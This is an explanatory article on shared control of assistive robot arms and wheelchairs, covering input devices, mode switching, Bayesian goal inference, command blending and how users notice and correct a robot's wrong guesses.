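# Shared control of assistive robots: how users judge and correct what the robot does

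## Assistive robots and the controls people use to steer them

Shared control moves a robot by combining a person's commands with commands that the robot's software computes. Its largest field of application is assistive robotics, where people with motor impairments, from causes such as spinal cord injury or cerebral palsy, steer a wheelchair or robot arm with a joystick, a breath tube or a few switches. These devices transmit much less information than the robot needs, so the software estimates what the user is trying to do and supplies part of the motion. The user cannot see this estimate, and it is sometimes wrong. Since only the user knows the true goal, the user has to watch what the robot does, judge whether it fits that goal, and correct it if not.

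Interest in shared control is growing. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviews 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 in three robotics venues. Of these, 49 were about assistive robots, more than any other application.

### The machines

A physically assistive robot helps a person by moving the person or moving things, whereas a socially assistive robot offers company or encouragement. This distinction comes from *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), which found that research concentrates on help with getting around, eating and housework. Dressing and washing get less attention, although many people need help with them.

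The powered wheelchair is the most familiar assistive robot. In 2014, *Cursor control by Kalman filter with a non-invasive body–machine interface* reported more than 150,000 users in the United States. Users usually drive the chair with a joystick. *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* describes how one or more switches let them use the same joystick to adjust the seat, backrest or footrest.

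A robot arm can be attached to such a chair. The Canadian firm Kinova sells one, the Jaco, which researchers also use often. According to Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide*, the arm weighs 5.4 kilograms, reaches 90 centimetres, lifts 1.6 kilograms at mid-range and moves its hand at up to 20 centimetres per second. The user controls it with the wheelchair's joystick or whatever other device steers the chair.

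Feeding robots do a narrower job. IFR's *Robots support people with limited mobility in hands and arms* (2021) names two commercial ones, Obi and Bestic. Researchers have also used general-purpose robots to feed people. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports a study with eight people with disabilities, none of whom had worked on the system before.

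People hope assistive robots will help them get tasks done and give them some time alone. Pascher (2024), in *An Interaction Design for AI-enhanced Assistive Human-Robot Collaboration*, points out that people who need near-constant care tire of constant company, and that even a few hours without a carer in the room can improve their lives.

### The controls

Controls differ in how many signals they send at once and in whether each signal can vary in strength. A proportional control, such as an ordinary joystick, lets the user set both direction and speed, while a discrete control only switches a movement on or off.

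*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared three commercial control devices. The joystick had three proportional axes: forward and back, left and right, and a twist of the stick. The sip-and-puff device, a tube the user inhales or exhales through, gave one proportional signal. The head array, a set of sensors around the headrest, gave one on/off signal. Eight of the 20 participants had a spinal cord injury. One of the eight had no upper-limb control and could not use the joystick, and another wore a neck brace and could not use the head array. People often have to use the device their body allows, which may not be the one that suits the robot.

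Many other controls exist, including ones operated with the tongue, the eyes or the voice. A brain-computer interface reads the brain's electrical activity, commonly through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), and turns it into commands. Researchers have steered powered wheelchairs this way. All of these controls have drawbacks. *Controlling a robotic arm for functional tasks using a wireless head-joystick* notes that gaze and voice controls can interfere with ordinary communication, which also relies on the eyes and voice.

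Newer sensors still provide control over far fewer axes than a robotic arm requires. In *Sensor-Placement-Agnostic Sonomyography*, Sueltz, Athithan and colleagues (2026) attached an ultrasound probe to the arm, neck or upper trunk and converted the movement of the underlying tissue into a control signal. All nine participants, including three with cervical spine injuries, could move a cursor smoothly along one axis. A preliminary two-axis version was difficult to calibrate and gave uneven control.

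### Degrees of freedom and modes

A degree of freedom is one independent way something can move. Driving a wheelchair across a floor takes little more than setting its speed and rate of turn, and a two-axis joystick can control both. A robot's hand has six degrees of freedom: three for its position (left/right, forward/back, up/down) and three for how it tilts and turns. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. An arm needs at least six joints to put its hand in any position at any angle, and a seventh joint lets the elbow swing aside while the hand stays where it is.

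Users seldom command the joints one by one. Under Cartesian control, they command the hand, and software works out how the joints should move. Commanding the hand and gripper still takes seven numbers. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes the robot's action as a list of these seven numbers, whereas the joystick it uses produces only two.

The usual solution is to divide the seven degrees of freedom into groups, called modes, and let the user control one group at a time. With *n* degrees of freedom and *m* input axes, the user needs at least *n*/*m* modes, rounded up. An arm with a gripper therefore needs three modes with a three-axis joystick, four with a two-axis joystick, and seven with a single-axis device. Kinova's factory settings use these same numbers of modes for both joysticks.

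Changing modes takes extra effort. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes the common commercial sip-and-puff system, in which the modes scroll past on a screen. The user waits for the right one, puffs to select it, and then sips or puffs to move the arm back and forth in that mode only. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, steered a mobile robot by moving his head. He changed between driving, arm and wrist modes with single, double, triple and held clicks of a mouse button, and the researchers revised the click patterns twice during the study at his suggestion.

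### One reach for a cup

Suppose a user wants to pick up a cup from a table with a Jaco and a two-axis joystick, and the cup is below the gripper and slightly to its left. In the factory settings, tilting the stick forward or left moves the gripper in that direction without changing its height. To lower the gripper, the user presses button 3, which reassigns the stick. Tilting back now lowers the gripper, and tilting left rotates the wrist instead of moving the gripper sideways. The fingers point past the cup, so the user presses button 2 and turns the hand to face it. The user then presses button 3 to return to horizontal motion for the last few centimetres, switches to finger mode, where tilting left closes the fingers, and returns to vertical mode to lift the cup.

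This reach takes five mode changes even without a mistake, and the user still has to bring the cup to their mouth. Drinking requires another setting, in which the wrist turns about the rim of an imaginary glass instead of the middle of the hand.

The arm's speed explains little of the delay, since the Jaco would cover its whole reach in under five seconds at full speed. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed 11 non-disabled people who used a three-axis joystick and standard mode switching to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. On average, a task took 111.9 seconds and involved 11.1 mode changes and 52.7 interruptions to joystick input, about one interruption every two seconds.

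Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured how much time people spend switching control modes in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*. Six able-bodied people spent 17.4 percent of their task time changing modes while the arm stood still. They got no faster over half an hour and more than 100 switches each. Herlant and her colleagues also interviewed three daily users of the Jaco arm, who found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in. A Kinova employee said this could be "a real nightmare". The users often gave up on basic tasks such as eating and left them to their carers.

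The timings all come from people without disabilities, and it isn't clear how well they apply to people with disabilities. In Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study, the number of mode switches correlated with how hard people found a task, but more weakly among participants with spinal cord injuries (0.26) than among the others (0.49).

Some of the burden also comes from a clumsy mapping of stick movements to robot motions, and a better mapping removes it. In Wang and colleagues' own scheme, pushing the stick forward moves the gripper across the horizontal plane in the direction the gripper points. This cut the average task to 76.8 seconds and 7.4 mode switches without estimating what the user wanted. Ordinary mode switching is therefore a fairly weak baseline for a shared-control system to beat. Tao and colleagues automated more of the process by having a large language model choose the mapping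 whenever the user paused for a second and a half.

### From direct teleoperation to full autonomy

In direct teleoperation, only the user's commands move the robot. In full autonomy, the robot does the whole task itself, and the user at most names the task. Shared control, which many researchers call "shared autonomy", lies between the two. Hagenow and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. They trace "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to about twenty years later. Shared control is also called assistive teleoperation when it helps a person steer a robot that would be hard to steer without help.

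Supervisory control and traded control are related to shared control but divide the work differently. In supervisory control, as the term was first used, the person sets a goal and an automatic routine works toward it. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns controlling the robot.

Many shared-control systems continuously blend the user's commands with the software's, and the blending weight, α, is the robot's share of the result. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), α ranges from 0 for direct teleoperation to 1 for full autonomy. If the user pushes left while the software computes a move straight ahead, an α of 0.5 sends the robot's hand diagonally between the two.

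Setting α to 1 would eliminate mode switching. But the robot would still have to work out which object the user wants, and many disabled users would rather stay in control even when doing so takes effort.

### The tissue and the cup

A user sits at a table where a tissue sticks up from its box, close to a cup. The user wants the tissue and pushes the joystick forward. Both objects lie ahead, so the push fits the cup about as well as the tissue, and the robot must work out which one the user wants.

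Goal inference means working out the user's goal from their commands. It produces a belief, which in robotics means a set of probabilities, one for each possible goal. The robot might start with 0.5 for each of two objects and move to 0.7 for the cup after the stick drifts to the right, though the drift may have been a tremor. To turn commands into probabilities, the software needs a model of how people steer. A common choice is the noisily rational user, who picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best. A number β sets how strongly the user favors better actions. The higher β is, the more heavily the software weighs a single push as evidence about the goal, even if the push was a stray one.

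A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The robot's policy for the tissue might be to move the gripper straight towards it, slow down when close and stop in front of it. The user also follows a policy, but the robot can observe only the resulting commands. A reward is a number that scores how good an action or outcome is, and a learning robot searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person supplies rewards, advice or corrections while the robot acts.

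A correction is an intervention that changes what the robot is doing or is about to do, such as pulling the joystick to the left when the gripper heads for the cup. Even when the cup arrives safely, it can matter to users whether they or the robot seemed to bring it. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing and controlling what happens.

### Why the shortest path can hide the goal

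To correct the robot in time, the user has to notice that it is going for the wrong object, and often the only clue is the way the arm moves. Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, distinguishes two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

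Suppose a robot is fetching a tissue that lies 10 centimetres to the left of a cup, and its gripper starts 60 centimetres from both. If the gripper moves straight towards the tissue, at the halfway point it is only 5 centimetres from where it would be if it were going to the cup. Someone who knew the goal would expect this path, but someone who didn't would learn very little about it from the first half of the movement. The gripper could instead swing left, until it is 15 centimetres off the centre line at the halfway point, and then curve back to the tissue. This path is more legible but less predictable. It is about 5 centimetres longer, which adds a quarter of a second at the Jaco's top speed, and it lets an observer almost rule out the cup with half the distance to go.

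*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same conflict for any reach towards one of two adjacent targets. The conflict matters in practice because typical planning software looks for short, efficient paths, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) observes. It mostly disappears when the targets are far apart, because a straight path then shows early which one the robot is reaching for. People also don't always expect the shortest path. In an experiment with a two-armed robot, Dragan found that people differed in how they expected it to move.

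Legible motion is one form of transparency, which covers any way of making the robot's internal state known to the user. A light on the tissue box or a spoken "tissue" would also reveal the robot's guess if the user was looking or listening at that moment, and the arm could keep to the straight path.

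## How the robot guesses the goal and blends its motion with the user's

While the user steers, a shared-control system repeats a short cycle many times a second. It reads the user's command, updates its estimate of the user's goal, computes its own movement and combines that movement with the command. Systems differ mostly in how they estimate the goal and how much of the final motion they control.

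### From a push to a belief

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each one. Suppose the user gives the command *u* while the gripper is at position *x*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

new *b*(*g*) = ( P(*u* | *x*, *g*) × *b*(*g*) ) / ( Σ P(*u* | *x*, *h*) × *b*(*h*) )

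Here P(*u* | *x*, *g*) is the probability that a user who wants goal *g* would give command *u* from position *x*. The sum runs over every goal *h* on the list, so the new probabilities again add up to 1. A goal's probability rises when a user who wants that goal is more likely to give the command than a user who wants something else.

To estimate how typical a command is, the robot uses the noisily rational user model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, write it this way:

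P(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp( β × *R*(*u*, *x*, *g*) ) / *Z*

The reward *R* is the distance by which the command brings the gripper closer to *g*, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing. *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all the commands the user could have given.

In the example of the tissue and the cup, the objects again stand 60 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 10 centimetres apart, one on each side of the centre line, and the robot starts with a belief of 50/50. Because the layout is symmetrical, *Z* and the effort penalty are the same for both goals, so only the progress can change the belief. A push straight ahead brings the gripper equally close to both objects, so the belief stays at 50/50 however often the user repeats the push.

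The user pushes 1 centimetre at an angle of 10 degrees towards the tissue. The gripper gets 0.996 centimetres closer to the tissue and 0.966 centimetres closer to the cup, a difference of about 0.03 centimetres. With β set to 10 per centimetre, a user who wants the tissue is exp(0.29), or about 1.34, times as likely to push this way as a user who wants the cup. The belief moves to about 57/43 in favour of the tissue. Five such pushes bring it to about 81/19, ignoring the small change in geometry as the gripper advances.

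The result depends heavily on β. The first angled push would move the belief only to 51/49 with β at 1, but to 95/5 with β at 100, so one twitch of the hand would almost decide the robot's guess.

The robot should treat only the user's commands as evidence of the user's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that a robot which also counted its own contribution would create a feedback loop, because each step it took towards the cup would raise its estimate of the probability that the user wanted the cup.

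### Blending the two commands

Once it has a belief, the robot can compute a command of its own, usually a step straight towards the likeliest goal. Policy blending then takes a weighted average:

final command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

According to Javdani and colleagues, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed that this formula covers many kinds of assistance, which differ only in the rule for α. For instance, a robot that takes over completely once its confidence passes a threshold uses an α that jumps from 0 to 1.

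Dragan and Srinivasa made α increase with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiments, they calculated confidence as 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the nearest target and *D* is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* were 30 centimetres, a robot 60 centimetres from the tissue would give no help, and one 15 centimetres away would have a confidence of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues use both the belief and the distance to set α. It stays at 0.4 until the belief in the most likely goal passes 0.6, then rises to at most 0.8 as the belief grows and the gripper gets nearer to the goal. Whenever the user lets go of the stick, α goes to 1. In a workspace 1 metre from corner to corner, the five angled pushes towards the tissue would give an α of about 0.46. The user is pushing 10 degrees to the left, and the tissue lies about 5 degrees to the left. If both commands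 have the same speed, the gripper moves off at between 7 and 8 degrees to the left.

A good rule for α is hard to find. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) warns against rules that are too timid, where the robot helps only when it is very confident, and rules that are too aggressive. A rule between the two is difficult to tune because the confidence estimate is noisy.

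Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, an α of 0.5 sends the arm into the vase.

### Helping before the goal is certain

If the robot waits to help until it is confident about the user's goal, the user may already have done most of the work. Javdani and colleagues noticed that the robot can often help without knowing the goal. If a tissue and a cup are both 60 centimetres ahead, for example, moving forward is right whichever one the user wants.

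Their method treats the user's goal as a hidden part of the situation. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. For each goal *g*, the robot calculates *Q*(*g*, *a*), the total cost still to come if it takes action *a* now and then continues to *g* in the best way. It picks the action with the lowest average cost, weighted by its belief:

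chosen action = the *a* that minimizes Σ *b*(*g*) × *Q*(*g*, *a*)

Solving a POMDP exactly is intractable when positions and movements are continuous, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization. It calculates each *Q* as though the robot would learn the true goal right after this step. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. This probably does little harm in shared control, since the user keeps supplying information by steering.

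Far from any object, the robot moves towards all the goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If the tissue and the cup are equally likely, the sideways movements towards them cancel out, but the forward movements add up to more than 99 percent of the speed the robot would use if it were certain of the goal. A gripper hovering exactly between the two objects would get no help, because they lie in opposite directions. The robot observes the user's command, chooses its own movement with that command in mind, and adds the two together without using α.

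Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. With hindsight optimization, they finished faster (p = 0.006), noticed that they were faster, and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

Even so, they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). This preference was not statistically significant with so few people, but they felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One participant acknowledged that hindsight optimization was a little faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

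The joystick recordings may explain why users preferred different methods. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the reaching and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, which apparently wasn't reaching the way they would have. Hindsight optimization assumes that users don't change their commands in response to the robot's help, which was clearly false for those who let it do most of the reaching.

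The second study used a harder and more realistic task. Twenty-three able-bodied people, aged 19 to 59, used a two-axis joystick with three modes to steer a Kinova Mico arm holding a fork, which they tried to position above one of three bites of food. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself. The analysis covers 22 of the 23 people.

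People succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with direct teleoperation or blending. They were also faster, changed modes less and moved the joystick less. Eight of the 22 people never changed modes while using it. Compared with direct teleoperation, blending reduced joystick movement but made no significant difference to success, time or mode changes. With blending, the robot's confidence in its prediction of the goal was too low for it to assist 69 percent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to rise enough for assistance to start. By then the user had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards.

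This time people liked hindsight optimization better than blending. Their feeling of control still fell with each increase in assistance, and on average they ranked direct teleoperation above both blending and full autonomy, though these differences weren't statistically significant. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but several people complained that they couldn't choose their food. Perhaps people mind losing control less when a task is hard enough for the help to be worth it. That could explain why the two studies' results differed, but the studies also had different participants and controls.

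When the camera gave the wrong position for a bite, a robot using hindsight optimization kept pulling the fork back to that spot while the user was trying to correct it.

### Finding the goals with a camera

Most of these methods need someone to tell the robot in advance which objects are on the table and where. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, get this information from a depth camera on the robot's hand instead. Their system, VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), turns the camera's view into a cloud of points in space and removes the table and the background. An object detector counts the objects, and the system sorts the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal.

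VOSA does not use Bayes' rule. It scores every goal afresh at each moment:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

Agreement measures how well the user's command lines up with a step straight towards the goal. Belsare and colleagues chose the two weights after a small pilot study. α rises with the highest score but never exceeds 0.8, so the user always keeps some influence over the motion.

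VOSA does not add up successive pushes, so five angled pushes affect the score no more than one does, except by bringing the gripper nearer. While the tissue and the cup are equally far away, a 10-degree push separates their scores by less than 0.01. The score depends mostly on distance, which barely distinguishes neighbouring objects until the reach is nearly over.

In a study with 18 people from a university campus, VOSA was faster than direct teleoperation on a simple pick-and-place task, and its times were within about 10 percent of those of a system that received the exact position of every object. Three of the 18 still preferred direct teleoperation in all three of the study's tasks. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) later used VOSA as the test system for comparing displays.

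### Guessing with common sense

Guessing the goal from position and direction alone ignores what people usually do with an object. Suppose a user moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, and the jar is closer to the laptop. A person watching would still guess that the pot is the goal. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) give this example in *CASPER* and try to reproduce that judgement with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text.

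CASPER first has one model list plausible combinations of an action and an object, such as pouring into the pot. A second model then picks one of them, based on recent images of the robot as the user steers it. The system runs this second step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers match. It says its guess aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action alone. In the blending formula, α is 0 until the user confirms and 1 afterward.

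Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER to steer a mobile robot through three tasks, each with several steps. They succeeded in 88.9 percent of attempts, compared with 76.4 percent under direct teleoperation and 45.0 percent with a Bayesian system. The Bayesian system judged goals only by their distance from the gripper. Ignoring the joystick probably doesn't explain its lower success rate, since a version that also used joystick commands performed about as well as the distance-only version on recorded data.

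Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, trained a vision-language model to identify both the user's current action and the larger task it belongs to. Someone who picks up an apple may want it on a plate or in a basket, so the robot must identify the task before it can continue. The user confirms the task before the robot takes over. In five tasks with a real arm, the operator steered for 35 percent less time than with GPT-4o in the model's place, and 40 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The trained model took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per guess, compared with about 2 to 3.5 seconds for the other two.

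These results come from only five trials per task, and the operator steered with a hand-tracking glove, which transmits far more information than a joystick or breath tube.

The model also made little use of the user's steering. Jia and colleagues scored how closely the meaning of its task description matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. It scored 0.82 with a series of images and 0.79 with a single image from the start of the action. Most of the guess must therefore come from the scene and from what the robot has already done. This should work well when the user wants the usual thing and less well otherwise. The model has no reliable measure of its own confidence, so the user has to catch its mistakes before confirming.

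Speech can remove the need to guess the goal. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the task aloud. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, then makes the large reaching movement. The system asks the user to step in when the robot is about to touch something, where such models tend to fail. But many disabled users cannot control a robot by speech, as Belsare and colleagues note. Some goals, such as the exact spot for putting something down, are also hard to state in words.

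A correct guess of the goal is of little use if the robot fails at the task, so *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) bases α on both the system's confidence in the goal and how likely the robot is to manage the task. To estimate the robot's ability, the system generates four versions of the planned movement and checks how much they differ and how jerky they are. It then multiplies the two estimates and passes the product through an S-shaped curve. If confidence in the goal is 0.9 but the robot's estimated ability is only 0.3, α is 0.34. If α depended on confidence in the goal alone, it would be 0.92. α drops further when the user and the robot try to move in different directions.

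Twelve people used this system to stack blocks and put them in a bin. They succeeded in 92 percent of trials, compared with 83 percent under direct teleoperation. When α depended only on confidence in the goal and disagreement between the commands, they succeeded in 44 percent, and when α was fixed at 0.5, they succeeded in 10 percent. Everyone did the direct teleoperation first, so practice may account for part of the 9-point advantage over it, but practice can't explain why the other two kinds of help did so much worse than no help. Participants rated the most successful system 3.66 out of 5 and direct teleoperation 3.96, a difference that was not significant.

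Du and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to steady the language model's guesses by carrying the belief over from one guess to the next. This reduced the rate of mistaken switches between goals from 3.8 to 1.1 percent, but the robot may respond more slowly when the user actually changes their mind.

### When two goals lie in the same direction

The robot can infer the user's goal from a command only if the command suits one goal better than another. From 60 centimetres away, one angled push raised the probability that the tissue was the goal from 50 to 57 percent. From 10 centimetres away, the same push would raise it to 84 percent. So for much of a reach towards two neighbouring objects, the robot has little evidence of which one the user wants.

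Hindsight optimization copes with this fairly well, because the robot can help straight away when a direction suits both goals. CASPER instead waits to see more of the user's steering, which made its guesses more accurate up to about 100 time steps. The user has to steer without help while it waits.

### When the goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the user wants none of them. Suppose the user wants to open a fridge far to the left and pushes towards it at 45 degrees. The push brings the gripper 0.76 centimetres closer to the tissue and 0.64 centimetres closer to the cup. With β at 10, one such push raises the probability of the tissue to 77 percent, and three raise it to 97 percent. A rule that ties α to this probability then gives the robot more control, even though the user doesn't want the tissue.

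*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) identifies the cause as the most likely goal looking good merely because the others look worse, which can happen even when it fits poorly. It proposes setting the robot's share of control by how well the user's commands fit that goal, regardless of how they fit the others. A push that gains 0.76 centimetres towards the tissue when it could have gained a full centimetre fits the tissue poorly, however badly it fits the cup.

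Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the user's goal is missing from the robot's list. Participants had to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. One system had only the two front objects on its list and kept steering towards them. Participants took longer and pushed harder with it than with direct teleoperation. They rated their frustration with it at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for direct teleoperation and 2.1 for VOSA, whose camera could find the third object. Nobody preferred the system with the incomplete list, and one person thought the task was impossible. Participants could get past the two front objects only because α was capped at 0.8.

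An outdated list hurt the system's performance much less. In another task, someone moved the objects after the system had received their positions, yet VOSA was not significantly faster than it.

A camera cannot help if the robot has not learned how to do the task, such as opening a fridge door it has never opened before. Some systems learn how to assist through reinforcement learning, but *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses imitation. It relies on people doing the same things every day. The robot records how the user steers it through a task and learns to do the same. The next time, it compares the first part of the movement with its records. If it finds a match, α increases and the robot continues as the user did before. If not, the robot returns control to the user and learns from the new steering.

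Jonnavittula and colleagues tested SARI in two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot with one disabled person who regularly uses a wheelchair-mounted arm. SARI matched existing methods on tasks those methods already covered and did better on new ones. However, users must first do each new task without help, and the tasks they most want help with may be the ones they find hardest to demonstrate.

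### When the user did not mean the command

All these methods treat the user's command as evidence of what the user wants, but a hand can slip, and a puff of breath can come out harder than the user intended. Under the noisily rational model, occasional slips do little harm if they go in all directions, because a stray push to the left and another to the right cancel out. A steady bias does not cancel out. If a user's hand always drifts 10 degrees to the left, five pushes meant to go straight ahead will give the same 81/19 belief as five pushes deliberately aimed that far left.

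Gopinath and Argall have proposed two ways to deal with unintended commands. Filtering blocks a command that the user probably didn't mean, so the arm stays still, while corrective assistance replaces it with the one the user probably meant.

Bayes' rule can supply the probabilities here too. Suppose a soft puff moves the gripper, a hard puff changes the mode, and there is a 90 percent chance that the user wants to move the gripper at this point in the task. This user's puffs come out hard 20 percent of the time when they mean a soft one and 90 percent of the time when they mean a hard one. When the sensor registers a hard puff, the probability that the user meant a soft one is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or two thirds.

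Corrective assistance would then move the gripper, which would be wrong one time in three. Filtering would do nothing, so the user would have to puff again, but the arm would not make a movement the user hadn't asked for. Both methods depend on knowing how often this user makes each kind of slip, and that may change as the user gets tired.

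## Why the user has to judge the robot's actions

Only the user can tell whether the robot has guessed the goal correctly, and in most systems the user has to work out the guess from how the arm moves. When two objects are close together, the arm can move the same way whether the guess is right or wrong.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spoon and a fork lying side by side. Belsare and colleagues point out that the user then has to guess whether the robot needs correcting.

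Liu and colleagues tested how much people can tell from the movement. In their simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, with help from a shared-control system that took the shortest path. The system paused halfway, and the participants said whether it had understood them and which target it had inferred. They felt understood in only 38 percent of trials. They named the inferred target correctly in 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The two targets lay in nearly the same direction from the starting point, so the test was close to a worst case.

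### Steering too long and correcting too late

A user who cannot see the robot's guess may steer when they don't need to. If the robot has correctly guessed that they want the tissue, they could let go of the joystick and wait. Not knowing this, they keep steering, which is effort that shared control should have saved them. Liu and colleagues found that people pushed the joystick less when the arm moved in a way that showed its target, so at least part of their usual steering was probably unnecessary.

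If the robot wrongly assumes the user wants the cup, the user may not notice until the gripper turns away from the tissue. Correcting it then takes more work, because the gripper has further to come back and many systems give the robot more control as it nears its supposed goal. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the user's share of the command can fall from 0.6 to 0.2 during a reach, so the same push on the stick has a third of the effect.

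Avoiding one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. A user who never lets go of the joystick will usually keep the arm away from the wrong object but gets little rest. Letting go early saves effort, but the user sometimes ends up with the wrong object.

### What a cue is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a hidden guess can cost. Suppose the robot picks the wrong object in 2 of every 10 reaches. Correcting it costs the user 1 unit of effort, whether or not the correction was necessary, and an uncorrected mistake costs 10. The user cannot tell the good reaches from the bad ones, so they have to treat all ten alike:

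never correct: 2 × 10 = 20

correct every time: 10 × 1 = 10

The best policy is to correct every time, even though eight of the ten corrections are unnecessary.

Now suppose the robot gives a cue to its guess, such as a light on the object, and the user reads it correctly 95 percent of the time. Of the 2 wrong reaches, the user spots 1.9 on average and misses 0.1. Of the 8 good ones, they mistake 0.4 for wrong ones. If they correct only the reaches that look wrong, the total is:

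(1.9 + 0.4) × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.3

The cue cuts the cost by two thirds without making the robot any better at guessing.

Given these penalties, a correction is worth making when the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. Without the cue, that chance is 20 percent on every reach. With the cue, it is 83 percent for the reaches that look wrong and 1.3 percent for the rest, which the user can leave alone.

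A user who reads the robot's cue correctly less than about 69 percent of the time does better to ignore it and correct every reach. The participants in Liu and colleagues' test read the robot correctly 54 percent of the time, so by this estimate they were sensible to steer constantly.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for something, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. Stepping in earned no points. For the glass, letting the robot continue earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 9 if it failed, so it made sense only if the robot's chance of success was above 75 percent. For the can, success earned 2 points and failure lost 4, so the threshold was 67 percent. Failure with a bottle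 lost no points.

In one study, the robot could handle every object, but inexperienced participants still stopped it from moving a glass. These participants could see which object the robot was reaching for, but a shared-control user may have to judge both where the arm is going and whether it will succeed once it gets there.

### When doing nothing counts as approval

Some robots also learn from what their users do, so a mistake the user misses can also affect later actions. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a model car under a human supervisor who took over only when necessary. While the supervisor left the car alone, the software labelled the car's driving "good enough". When the supervisor took over, the software labelled the driving just before the takeover as bad and used the supervisor's own driving as an example to copy.

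An earlier method that learned only from the supervisor's takeovers also taught the car to avoid collisions, but the car weaved because most of its examples were abrupt rescues. Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene, and it made the steering about 38 percent less jerky. But it assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. In a simulation with a supervisor who almost never stepped in, the car failed to learn.

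*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks. The participants tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Its action at the moment of takeover was typically no worse than the actions they had let pass. A robot that treats everything it did before the stall as approved could therefore learn some of the actions that caused the stall.

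Waiting for progress to stall would work especially badly with the tissue and the cup. If the gripper starts 60 centimetres from both and goes straight to the cup, it also gets closer to the tissue until the last centimetre. A user who watched only the distance to the tissue would see nothing wrong until the gripper had almost reached the cup, and by then the robot would have recorded most of the reach as good enough.

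Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also learn from the absence of corrections, but they use a fuller model of why people step in. For any action the user might take instead, the model is:

P(step in) = Φ( value of the user's action − value of the action they expect from the robot − *c* )

Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and −1 becomes 16 percent. The formula uses the action the user expects because the user has to decide before the robot acts. The number *c* stands for the effort of stepping in. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake.

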